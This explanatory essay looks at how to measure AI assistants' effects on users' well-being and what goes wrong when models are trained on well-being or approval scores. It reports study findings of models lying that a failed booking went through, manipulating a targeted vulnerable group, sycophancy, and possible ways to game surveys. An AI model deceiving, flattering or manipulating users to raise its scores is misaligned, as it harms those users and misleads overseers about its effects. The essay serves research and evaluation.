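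The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score, including the WHO-5, a five-question scale about recent mood. The WHO-5 is very different from the WHOQOL-BREF, although they have the same publisher. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to −0.03. The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation near 1, so both differences are small.

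People acted on the advice, but it improved their well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did. Because everyone had one of the two conversations, the trial can't show whether either was better than none.

For a longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model, ranging from a cold, formal one to a warm one that encouraged bonding, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy.

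Participants answered questions about depression, anxiety, mood, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Neither score differed detectably between users of the warm and cold versions. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). A company that looked only at these scores would have missed two effects of the warm versions. Their users were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more interested in having an AI companion in future, by 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5).

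Discussing their emotions for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than debating policy did, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11).

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke, and measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The researchers point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

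Most worryingly, people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. But nobody was assigned to heavy use. A man whose friends are away for a fortnight might feel lonely and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. The comparisons between typing and speaking have a less obvious flaw. Voice users were slightly less lonely than people who typed, but Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, which was higher with voice. That adjustment can reintroduce some of the bias that random assignment prevents.

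The fourth trial is the most relevant to the flattering GPT-4o update. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Over three weeks, people with an assistant had twelve conversations about personal matters, many about something unwise they were considering. Those with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent about as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no different.

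This is encouraging for the Secure Flourish Measure, which has a similar question about whether relationships are as satisfying as the person wants. It is less encouraging for anyone who planned to rely on measures of mood. But as Ruan and colleagues note, the main results compare the flattering assistant with the neutral one, even though the trial also had a group with no AI.

### Trials in which one group goes without

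Researchers can study how assistants affect existing users by asking some of them to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days, and a browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, not for company.

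Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95 per cent interval of about 0.01 to 0.19. People in that group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Some had asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader psychological well-being, during the break or afterwards.

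This is the best evidence so far that an assistant can affect people's social lives even when they use it for work. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who had given up AI for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable. All of them had been willing to stop for $40 a week, so they may depend on AI less than other users do. About 19 per cent of those in the two-week group who finished the study had used AI when they weren't supposed to. Stopping for two weeks may also not have exactly the opposite effects of starting.

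*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a well-being app whose chatbot suggests activities such as complimenting someone. Some of the 486 American students in the trial got the app, and the rest went on a waiting list. Over six weeks, students with the app did better on a broader scale of flourishing that covers meaning, engagement, relationships and self-acceptance. Their scores held steady while the other group's fell slightly. The app group also did better on loneliness, belonging, positive mood, resilience and mindfulness, but not on depression, anxiety or stress.

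It shows that a broad questionnaire can register a difference within six weeks, at least for an app designed to improve what the questionnaire measures. But the evidence is fragile. The p-values for the six improvements lie between 0.02 and 0.05, so none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing so many outcomes. Students on the waiting list also knew they were missing out, which may have affected their answers. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

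| Trial | People | Length | Groups compared | Effect on emotional or overall well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or hobbies | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) at follow-up |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold AI | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice; three kinds of topic | Not among the four main measures |
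| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Flattering, neutral, challenging or no AI | No significant difference in mood between the AI versions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks, follow-up 2 weeks later | Fourteen days or one day without AI | About 0.07 (−0.06 to 0.19) at follow-up |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 6 weeks | Well-being app or waiting list | Small gain on a flourishing scale |

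### Asking people whether AI has helped them

Surveys that simply ask people about AI's influence produce much more positive results. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79 per cent of 1,025 Americans said that AI's overall influence on their lives was positive. The figure was 64 per cent for work and 67 per cent for personal life. Only about 4 per cent in each case called the influence negative.

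To answer the question, people have to judge what effect AI has had on them. A woman could do this well only by comparing her life with the one she would have had without AI, which she never experienced. She can remember that ChatGPT helped her finish a report on time, but she has no memory of the conversation she would have had if she had asked a colleague for help instead.

The advice trial shows how such judgments can go wrong. Luettgau and colleagues asked people at the follow-up whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. But people rated advice about hobbies just as highly as advice about their problems. If we had seen only the ratings from people who discussed their problems, we might have concluded that discussing them with an AI was especially helpful.

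People's opinions of AI still matter. If an assistant saves someone an hour a day, she may be right to call it a good influence even if her life satisfaction stays the same. On a desire theory of well-being, getting more of what she wants could itself be a benefit. But her answer is evidence about what she thinks AI has done, and researchers would need a trial to check whether she is right. The MIT survey also used Harvard's flourishing questions, but one such survey can show only whether people who use or like AI are flourishing, not whether AI is the reason.

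Measuring the same people before and after they start using a product is better, but it still doesn't show how they would have changed without it. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), co-written by researchers from the company Slingshot AI, followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. Users rated their life satisfaction, relationships and sleep at the start and again after four weeks, with no control group. People often sign up for such a product during a bad week. Suppose they join because their score has dropped to one point below average, and scores a month apart correlate at 0.7. We would then expect them to be only 0.7 points below average a month later, a gain of 0.3 points, even if the chatbot had no effect.

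### How many people a trial needs

A gain of 0.3 points would be large for a general assistant, which most people use for a few minutes a day. Suppose a developer wants to be able to detect a gain of 0.1 points on the Secure Flourish Measure's scale from 0 to 10. By the usual convention, the trial should have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the gain is real, and a 5 per cent chance if there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is

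$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the gain. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent and 80 per cent. If σ is 1.8, each group needs about 5,100 people.

The developer can do better by giving everyone the questionnaire before the trial starts. Much of the variation in final scores comes from differences that were already there, and the analysis can remove that part. If the scores before and after correlate at ρ, the number needed falls to

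$$n_{\text{adjusted}} = n(1 - \rho^2)$$

With a correlation of 0.7, that is 51 per cent of the original number, or about 2,600 people per group. The assumed 0.7 is reasonable but may be slightly optimistic. *Psychometric properties of the Spanish version of the Flourishing Scale* reports a correlation of 0.66 over one month in Honduras for a different flourishing questionnaire. That correlation would raise the number to about 2,900 per group.

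| Average gain to detect | People per group | People per group, with a baseline correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 points | 1,300 | 650 |
| 0.1 points | 5,100 | 2,600 |
| 0.05 points | 20,300 | 10,400 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many participants. The trial by Zhao and colleagues was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, or about half a point on this scale. University researchers would struggle to pay for a trial ten times the size, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit 10,000 of them in a day.

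A change of 0.1 points in the average is worth looking for, even though hardly anyone would notice a change that small in their own life, because an average can conceal much larger changes. If a new version of an assistant lowered the scores of 5% of users by two points and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.1.

Small effects are even harder to detect in composite scores. The gap of 0.19 that Ibrahim and colleagues found on a seven-point scale would be about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. If flattery lowered both relationship answers on the Secure Flourish Measure by that much and did not change the other ten, the composite would drop by only 0.05. A trial would need about 20,000 people per group to detect that drop, or half as many with a good baseline. A trial measuring only satisfaction with social interactions would need about 400 per group. So a developer should choose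 in advance the domains the assistant is most likely to affect and test each separately.

### How much scores change in a year anyway

People's scores also go up and down for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. They change jobs, fall ill, make up with a sister, or fill in the form on a better day. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 and correlate at 0.7 from one occasion to the next, the standard deviation of the change is

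$$1.8\sqrt{2(1 - 0.7)} \approx 1.4$$

About a third of people would then move up or down by more than 1.4 points, fourteen times the effect the developer is looking for. A trial can still detect that effect because these movements largely cancel out across thousands of people.

Data from the Global Flourishing Study could replace these assumed figures with real ones. Participants answered the same twelve questions in the first two rounds, or waves, an average of 417.5 days apart (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, *Cohort update*, 2026). Since April 2026, anyone has been able to download both waves without registering a study (Baylor's Institute for Global Human Flourishing, *Waves 1 and 2 of the Global Flourishing Study Are Now Open*, 2026). A developer could use the data to work out how much scores vary, and how far they move in about a year, in the country where it plans a trial, before recruiting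 anyone.

Padgett and colleagues cite research suggesting that life satisfaction and meaning are fairly stable over one or two years. This stability helps the baseline adjustment, because earlier scores correlate more highly with later ones. But an outcome that seldom changes in a year may not change much after a month with a new assistant.

The two waves also show why a developer can't just compare this year's users with last year's. In Israel, some participants first answered before the war began on 7 October 2023, and others answered after. If a company had launched an assistant there in September and measured its users again in December, it might have blamed the assistant for the effects of the war. A randomized trial would help separate the two because both groups would have lived through the war.

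### Effects that take longer than a trial

The longest of the six trials lasted six weeks. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that some effects of AI appear only after long use. They compare AI to satellite navigation, which can weaken people's own sense of direction. Someone who stops asking colleagues for help this month may not miss them until she needs a reference next year.

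Even the short trials contain hints of slow effects. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, participants who went two weeks without AI felt no more competent or autonomous than the control group when that period ended. Two weeks later, they scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than the control group on both measures. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer also had larger falls in loneliness, although the time they spent using it each day made no difference.

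A change in loneliness could also affect broader well-being scores later. *Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study* reports that loneliness in the first wave was among the more prominent predictors of flourishing in the second. This doesn't prove that loneliness affects flourishing, even though the analysis adjusted for other differences between people. Still, a two-week trial that finds more loneliness but no change in flourishing may have ended too early to detect one.

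Longer studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. The researchers tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 replied, so we don't know how the other 743 were doing. Among those who replied, sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. The study wasn't randomized, so people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to the chatbot.

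| Study | Time between first and last survey | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | About 95% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 91% of those who began the conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 3 weeks, before the later follow-up | 80% |
| Global Flourishing Study, first two waves | About 14 months | 62% |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About 12 months | 37% |

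Dropout can bias the results as well as shrink the sample. Suppose users would average 7 without a new version, and the new version lowers a fifth of them from 7 to 5. The true average is now 6.6. If half of the people it harmed stop answering surveys, those who remain average 6.8, and nearly half of the decline is missing from the results. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 26 per cent of the control group and 14 per cent of the two-week group left before the end, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

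Researchers can correct for dropout by giving more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left, or by estimating the missing answers. These corrections work if the data already collected explain who leaves, but not if people leave because of something that happened after their last survey, such as a breakdown. Padgett and colleagues say they cannot rule this out in the Global Flourishing Study, where the share of participants who stayed ranged from 90.5 per cent in China to 23.5 per cent in Hong Kong. A company's best remedy is to keep surveying everyone it assigned to a group, including people who have stopped using the product, and to pay them to reply.

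### Getting used to an assistant

The timing of a survey also matters because people adapt. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first found the warm versions of the AI more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. After twenty sessions the gap was only 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. The brief lift in mood after talking to a warm version also faded over the month, while people became sadder about conversations ending. A company that surveyed its users in the first week would have favoured the warm version much more than one that waited until the fourth.

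The standards people use to judge their lives can also shift over time. The analysis by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the flattering assistant made people feel almost as understood as their friends did, which made the friends seem worse by comparison. If those users later came to expect less of their friends, their questionnaire scores would fall and then rise, even though the friendships had not improved.

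Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what people do or would choose. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would take a personal problem to an AI or to a human. The paper found that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Such a shift might greatly affect someone's friendships a few years later, even if all their answers about well-being stayed the same.

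### When a trial finds no change

A company whose trial finds no significant harm can call its assistant harmless only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out all but very small harms. On a scale with a standard deviation of 1.8, the result that Kirk and colleagues report for emotional health would be zero, give or take 0.09 points. That rules out all but a very small average difference between warm and cold versions over four weeks. Zhao and colleagues' follow-up result for broader well-being is also not significant, but its interval would run from −0.1 to 0.35 points. Giving up AI for two weeks may therefore have made no difference to people's well-being, or it may have raised it by a third of a point.

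Even a narrow interval around zero describes only the average effect, so some users could still get worse while others improve. Luettgau and colleagues checked for this by counting the people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety crossed a clinical threshold between the first and last surveys. About 6 to 8 per cent did, whichever conversation they had been assigned. This result is reassuring about a single conversation in the general population, but it does not show that months of use are safe for people in crisis.

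The interval also applies only to the comparison the researchers made and the questions they asked. Kirk and colleagues compared warm AI with cold AI, so their result doesn't show that four weeks of AI use is harmless.

A better rule is for the company to state before the trial the largest average loss it would accept, and to release the new version only if the interval excludes losses that large or larger. If the limit is 0.1 points, a version that makes no difference has an 80 per cent chance of passing in a trial with the same 5,100 people per group, or 2,600 with a good baseline. A company that instead releases every version for which it finds no significant harm has a reason to run small trials. With 100 people per group and no baseline, a version that lowered its users' scores by half a point on average would pass about half the time.

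## What goes wrong when a system is trained to raise the score?

In the trials described so far, researchers used questionnaires only to measure how people were doing, and nobody adjusted the assistants to raise the scores. Goodhart's law becomes a concern when a developer trains a model on well-being scores or keeps releasing whichever version scores best. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon" them.

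People with better lives tend to give higher answers on well-being surveys. Validation studies observed this pattern among people whose answers nobody was trying to raise.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a measure can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can happen at once.

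The regressional kind needs only an imperfect measure. If a measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus random error,

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

then whoever picks the highest score tends to pick a large error along with a large benefit.

Suppose a developer builds 1,000 versions of an assistant and measures how much each one changes its users' average score. The real effects on well-being differ between versions with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The versions also affect how people describe their lives, for example by encouraging upbeat language, and these effects have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two are unrelated, the measured effects have a standard deviation of

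$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.224$$

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version therefore shows a gain of about 3.24 × 0.224, or 0.72 points. Real benefit makes up a fifth of the variance (0.01 out of 0.05), so it also makes up about a fifth of the winner's gain, or 0.14 points. Larger trials would not help, because the other 0.58 points come from a lasting effect on how users answer, not from chance in who took part.

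The developer has still done some good, with a gain of 0.14 points. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat because you can "just use Bayes". Here, multiplying every measured gain by one fifth gives a realistic estimate of the benefit. But this leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer still misses the version that helps people most, which would produce a gain of about 0.32 points. The correction also requires knowing how large the reporting effects are, which the developer can't learn from the survey alone.

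The result could be much worse if the errors did not follow a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If five of the 1,000 versions use a trick that adds two points to people's answers without helping them, one of those five will almost certainly score highest, with a gain of about 2.3 points, of which about 0.05 is real. If the trick also does half a point of real harm, and still adds two points overall, the top-scoring version leaves its users nearly half a point worse off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

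These examples mostly treat benefit and error as unrelated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption. Dropping it is realistic for an assistant, because flattery could raise people's survey scores while damaging their friendships.

In the extremal kind, optimisation leads to conditions in which nobody has checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. The Secure Flourish Measure includes a question about how often people worry about their monthly expenses. Ordinary respondents who worry less probably tend to have more secure finances. Hard optimisation might produce users who never worry because they have stopped opening their bills.

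The causal kind arises when a developer intervenes at the wrong point in a chain of causes. Good friendships make people feel content, which leads them to give higher survey scores. An assistant that makes people feel content directly can raise their scores without improving their friendships. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in training language models. If informative answers tend to be long, an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

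The adversarial kind of failure involves someone with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly legendary story in which British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. A product team whose bonus depends on well-being scores might survey only users who have just thanked the assistant. A capable enough model might also find ways to manipulate the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this as unlikely in the models used in its experiments but possible in later ones. Something similar can happen without the model wanting anything, because training strengthens whatever behaviour precedes a high score, including behaviour that misleads people.

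### What happened when developers trained on approval

The closest case that has been tested is training on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, such as by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

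In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist. The researchers designed just 2 per cent of these users to be gullible or over-dependent on the model, and to reward it for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no problem with the manipulative models.

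The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a model can learn in training to find a small group of users who reward manipulation, and that a good average can hide what happens to them. It can't show how often real people reward manipulation, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would rate the answers.

Meta tried training on real users. As Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, people using its chatbot could attach a heart to a message, and did so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained an automatic grader to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside grades for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to three versions:

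| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Comparison version | Comparison version |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small fall |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger fall |

Safety grades also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. The training made the model's tone more bubbly. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so a model trained too hard on hearts kept writing farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

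Across ten earlier versions of the model, the grader's predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts, but Meta had not trained any of those versions to attract hearts. When it did, hearts rose as predicted while helpfulness fell. A grader can therefore still predict a measure accurately after that measure has begun to diverge from what the developer wanted.

OpenAI also trained its flattering GPT-4o update on users' reactions, among other changes. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial alone and that none of its release tests specifically tracked flattery. The company has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user data look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could make momentary flattery less rewarding, but a satisfied user is not necessarily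 better off.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, show why approval is a risky target. They first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In a set of Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still endorsed the writer 51 per cent of the time.

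The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, after talking to the endorsing model.

| Outcome | Difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
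| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

People rated the flattering model higher, even though it left them less willing to make up with someone. A developer that trained on those ratings would reward this harm. Many participants also described the flattering model as objective or fair, so they could hardly have corrected for the flattery in their ratings.

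The experiment had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving model making people more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues mostly measured intentions after a single conversation, but they also found that people who had talked to the approving model were less likely to apologise or admit fault in a letter to the other person (50 per cent against 75). They suggest that training on such ratings has already made models more flattering. This is plausible, especially after the GPT-4o update, but they didn't test it by training a model on the ratings.

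Replacing users' ratings with an automatic grader may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a grader that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It still sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions.

### How an assistant could change the answers

Unlike a blood-pressure pill, an AI assistant can talk with a user the evening before she fills in a well-being survey, and it may remember what she said last month. There are at least five ways it could raise her score without improving her life.

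The system could raise a user's score by improving her mood just before the survey. The Secure Flourish Measure asks how people usually feel, but a cheerful conversation that morning might still affect their answers. Meta's model learned something similar when it began saying goodbye at the point where users tended to give hearts. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, talking to a warm AI also briefly lifted people's mood. It is still only a prediction that an assistant would learn to time its warmth to a well-being survey.

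The system could raise a user's score by lowering the standard by which she judges her life. If an assistant kept telling her that most marriages are as distant as hers, her relationship score might rise while her marriage stayed the same. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery from an assistant made people less satisfied with their real social interactions, which is evidence that an assistant can shift the standard, though in the opposite direction. Nobody has shown a system learning to lower people's standards to get a better score.

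A system could go further and change what the user wants. A woman who gives up on a career she cares about may feel less frustrated and report a more satisfying life. Williams and colleagues saw a small version of this with simulated users, when their model discouraged them from taking trips it had failed to book. In some real conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that an assistant labelled people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they valued. This could change what people want from each other, but nobody had trained the assistant on a well-being score, so it isn't evidence of a system gaming one.

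An assistant could also raise the score by changing who is left to answer. Suppose a tenth of users score 4 and the rest score 7, for an average of 6.7. If the assistant is curt with the unhappy users and half of them leave, the average rises to 6.84 although nobody is better off. Training on hearts already relies on a very selective group of answers, because the hearts came disproportionately from conversations about things like personal writing and bonding with the AI. But there is no evidence yet of a system learning to drive unhappy people away.

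Finally, the system could neglect whatever the survey leaves out. This requires no manipulation, because training optimizes for what counts towards the reward. In one observed example, Meta's helpfulness grades fell even though helpfulness was still part of the reward. Knowledge and autonomy would not be part of the reward at all for a system trained only on the twelve questions of the Secure Flourish Measure.

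### Would well-being scores be harder to game?

Approval and well-being scores both come from the user, which is a serious weakness. If an assistant convinces a man that he was right to cut off his brother, he may rate the conversation highly and report being content with his relationships, but neither answer would include his brother's view.

But a well-being survey asks about the user's life, not about the assistant. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, a developer using relationship questions would have had a reason to reject the flattering version, while a developer using ratings might have kept it. The delay before the survey also helps, because a pleasant goodbye can earn a heart within seconds, but its effect on mood has probably worn off by the time a survey arrives three weeks later.

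The same delay makes the score very hard to train on. Between two surveys, someone might have 200 conversations with an assistant, change jobs and catch flu. If her score rises by half a point, the developer can't tell which conversation helped, or whether any did. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. Even Meta, which has quick and plentiful data, found that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the product, can be much harder to predict from a model's answers.

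A large company could avoid the problem by comparing whole versions of a system instead of individual conversations. A trial needs about 2,600 people per group to detect a gain of 0.1 points, according to the calculation in the last section, so testing 1,000 versions would take about 2.6 million users. The biggest companies could do this, and they would then be in the same position as the developer in the earlier example.

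The other way around the delay is to train an automatic grader to predict, from a conversation, what the user will say in a survey weeks later. The developer could then reward the assistant immediately. But this removes most of the protection that the delay gave. The grader will have learned which conversations precede high scores from examples that nobody had yet optimised. The assistant can then earn rewards by producing conversations that resemble those, even if they don't affect how the user feels three weeks later.

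### The case for training on well-being anyway

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should accept some of these difficulties because the present targets are worse. Assistants now give advice about relationships and hard decisions, where what people want to hear is often not what helps them. Someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is losing enthusiasm may get a soothing reply each time. Each reply can be reasonable on its own, but over weeks the replies may keep her from facing the obvious. Rating them one at a time will never show this effect.

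Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available mode optimised and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and could choose whether the assistant simply does what they ask, thinks a problem through with them, or challenges them as a coach would. The assistant would explain briefly why it disagreed, and users could overrule it. Companies would still use ordinary preference training for work such as coding and summarising.

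To train such a mode, they suggest three kinds of signal:

| Signal | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in a single reply | Reward replies that, for example, invite the user to consider another person's perspective | Researchers still have to show that these replies lead to better lives |
| Predicted outcome | Train a grader to predict how a conversation will turn out, and use it to reward earlier steps | The assistant can learn to please the grader |
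| Comparison of whole conversations | Prefer those that ended in less regret or greater clarity | Slow and expensive, because people have to report the outcomes later |

The first is the cheapest and the third is the most expensive. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that better credit assignment doesn't settle which outcome to aim for. They also want developers to set explicit limits on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouraging people to escalate conflicts, rather than rely on a good overall score to prevent them.

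Researchers would use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, only to evaluate a mode across a whole study, along with measures specific to the decision someone faced. They would use follow-up surveys as training signals only after validating them for that purpose.

Critics say that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to collect. Anderson and colleagues reply that engagement and retention already shape people's lives, and nobody audits the effects. This is a strong argument for measuring long-term outcomes but a weaker one for training on them, because a company could measure them without using them in training. Making the mode optional answers some of the worry about paternalism, but the people who most enjoy being told they are right may be the least likely to switch it on.

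Recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and video sites, give another reason for caution. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, describe how platforms found that clicks and likes often didn't match users' longer-term interests, and set out to optimise for long-term value instead. In practice, they mostly defined that value as users coming back. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, want AI developers to train for long-term well-being, but they say that measuring and optimising for it is still unsolved even for recommender systems.

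Ruan and colleagues go furthest on paper, with the objective $R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$, where Π is profit or output and $F$ is flourishing. No training process has access to $F$ itself, only to a measurement of it. If $E$ is everything that raises the measurement without improving anyone's life, the system would really maximise

$$\hat{R} = \alpha\Pi + \beta(F + E)$$

Raising β, as they recommend for a future of abundance, puts more weight on both flourishing and the error. They also consider surveys too slow for companies adopting AI quickly, and want indicators that can be tracked in real time. Those would be useful for spotting problems, but they would also be easier to optimise than surveys.

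Their warning that the framework is not a ready-made reward function addresses this problem much better than the formula does. For now, it makes more sense to use $F$ to decide whether to release a system than to train one. A developer could train an assistant on written principles, measure its users' well-being in trials, and have people revise the principles when the results are bad. The scores would still influence the system, but only after someone had examined how it was getting them.

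### Which safeguards would help?

Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some forms of this problem are unavoidable because of what metrics are. But a developer can make particular kinds of gaming harder.

A developer could test the system on a questionnaire that played no part in training, for example by training on the Secure Flourish Measure and checking the result with the WHOQOL-BREF. This would expose tricks that depend on particular wording, but not a general habit of describing everything in glowing terms, because that raises scores on both questionnaires. In the example with 1,000 versions, suppose half of the variance in reporting effects is specific to the first questionnaire and half is common to both. The winner's apparent gain would then fall from 0.72 on the first questionnaire to about 0.43 on the second, which is still three times the real benefit.

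The second questionnaire also stops being an independent check if the developer uses it repeatedly. If each harmful version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the developer tests twenty of them, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

An outside organisation could run the survey several weeks after people last used the assistant and keep the dates from both the product team and the assistant. The assistant then couldn't raise scores by being cheerful just before the survey, and the team couldn't choose whom to ask. If the organisation also surveyed people who had stopped using the product, driving unhappy users away would no longer raise the score. But lowered standards and changed desires can last for years, so a delayed survey would still record them as improvements. Waiting longer also gives other events in people's lives more time to affect their answers.

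Checks on behaviour are better at catching those changes. Researchers can see whether users spend time with friends, ask the friends how things are going, or test what users can do without the assistant. A man whose standards have fallen may say his friendships are fine even though his diary shows he hasn't seen anyone since March. Behaviour can also mislead, because he might be enjoying the solitude, and an assistant trained to increase social contact might nag people into socialising when they hate it. Collecting such data from millions of users would also seriously invade their privacy, so researchers should do it only in studies with volunteers.

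Minimum scores for each domain, like the thresholds that Ruan and colleagues propose, stop a system from sacrificing relationships to raise happiness. They work only if the answers are honest, because an assistant that inflates people's answers also lifts them above the minimum. They don't protect goods that the survey's domains leave out. If the developer looks only at averages, they also don't protect small groups, such as the vulnerable 2 per cent in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. The developer would need to choose vulnerable groups in advance and recruit enough people to study each group separately.

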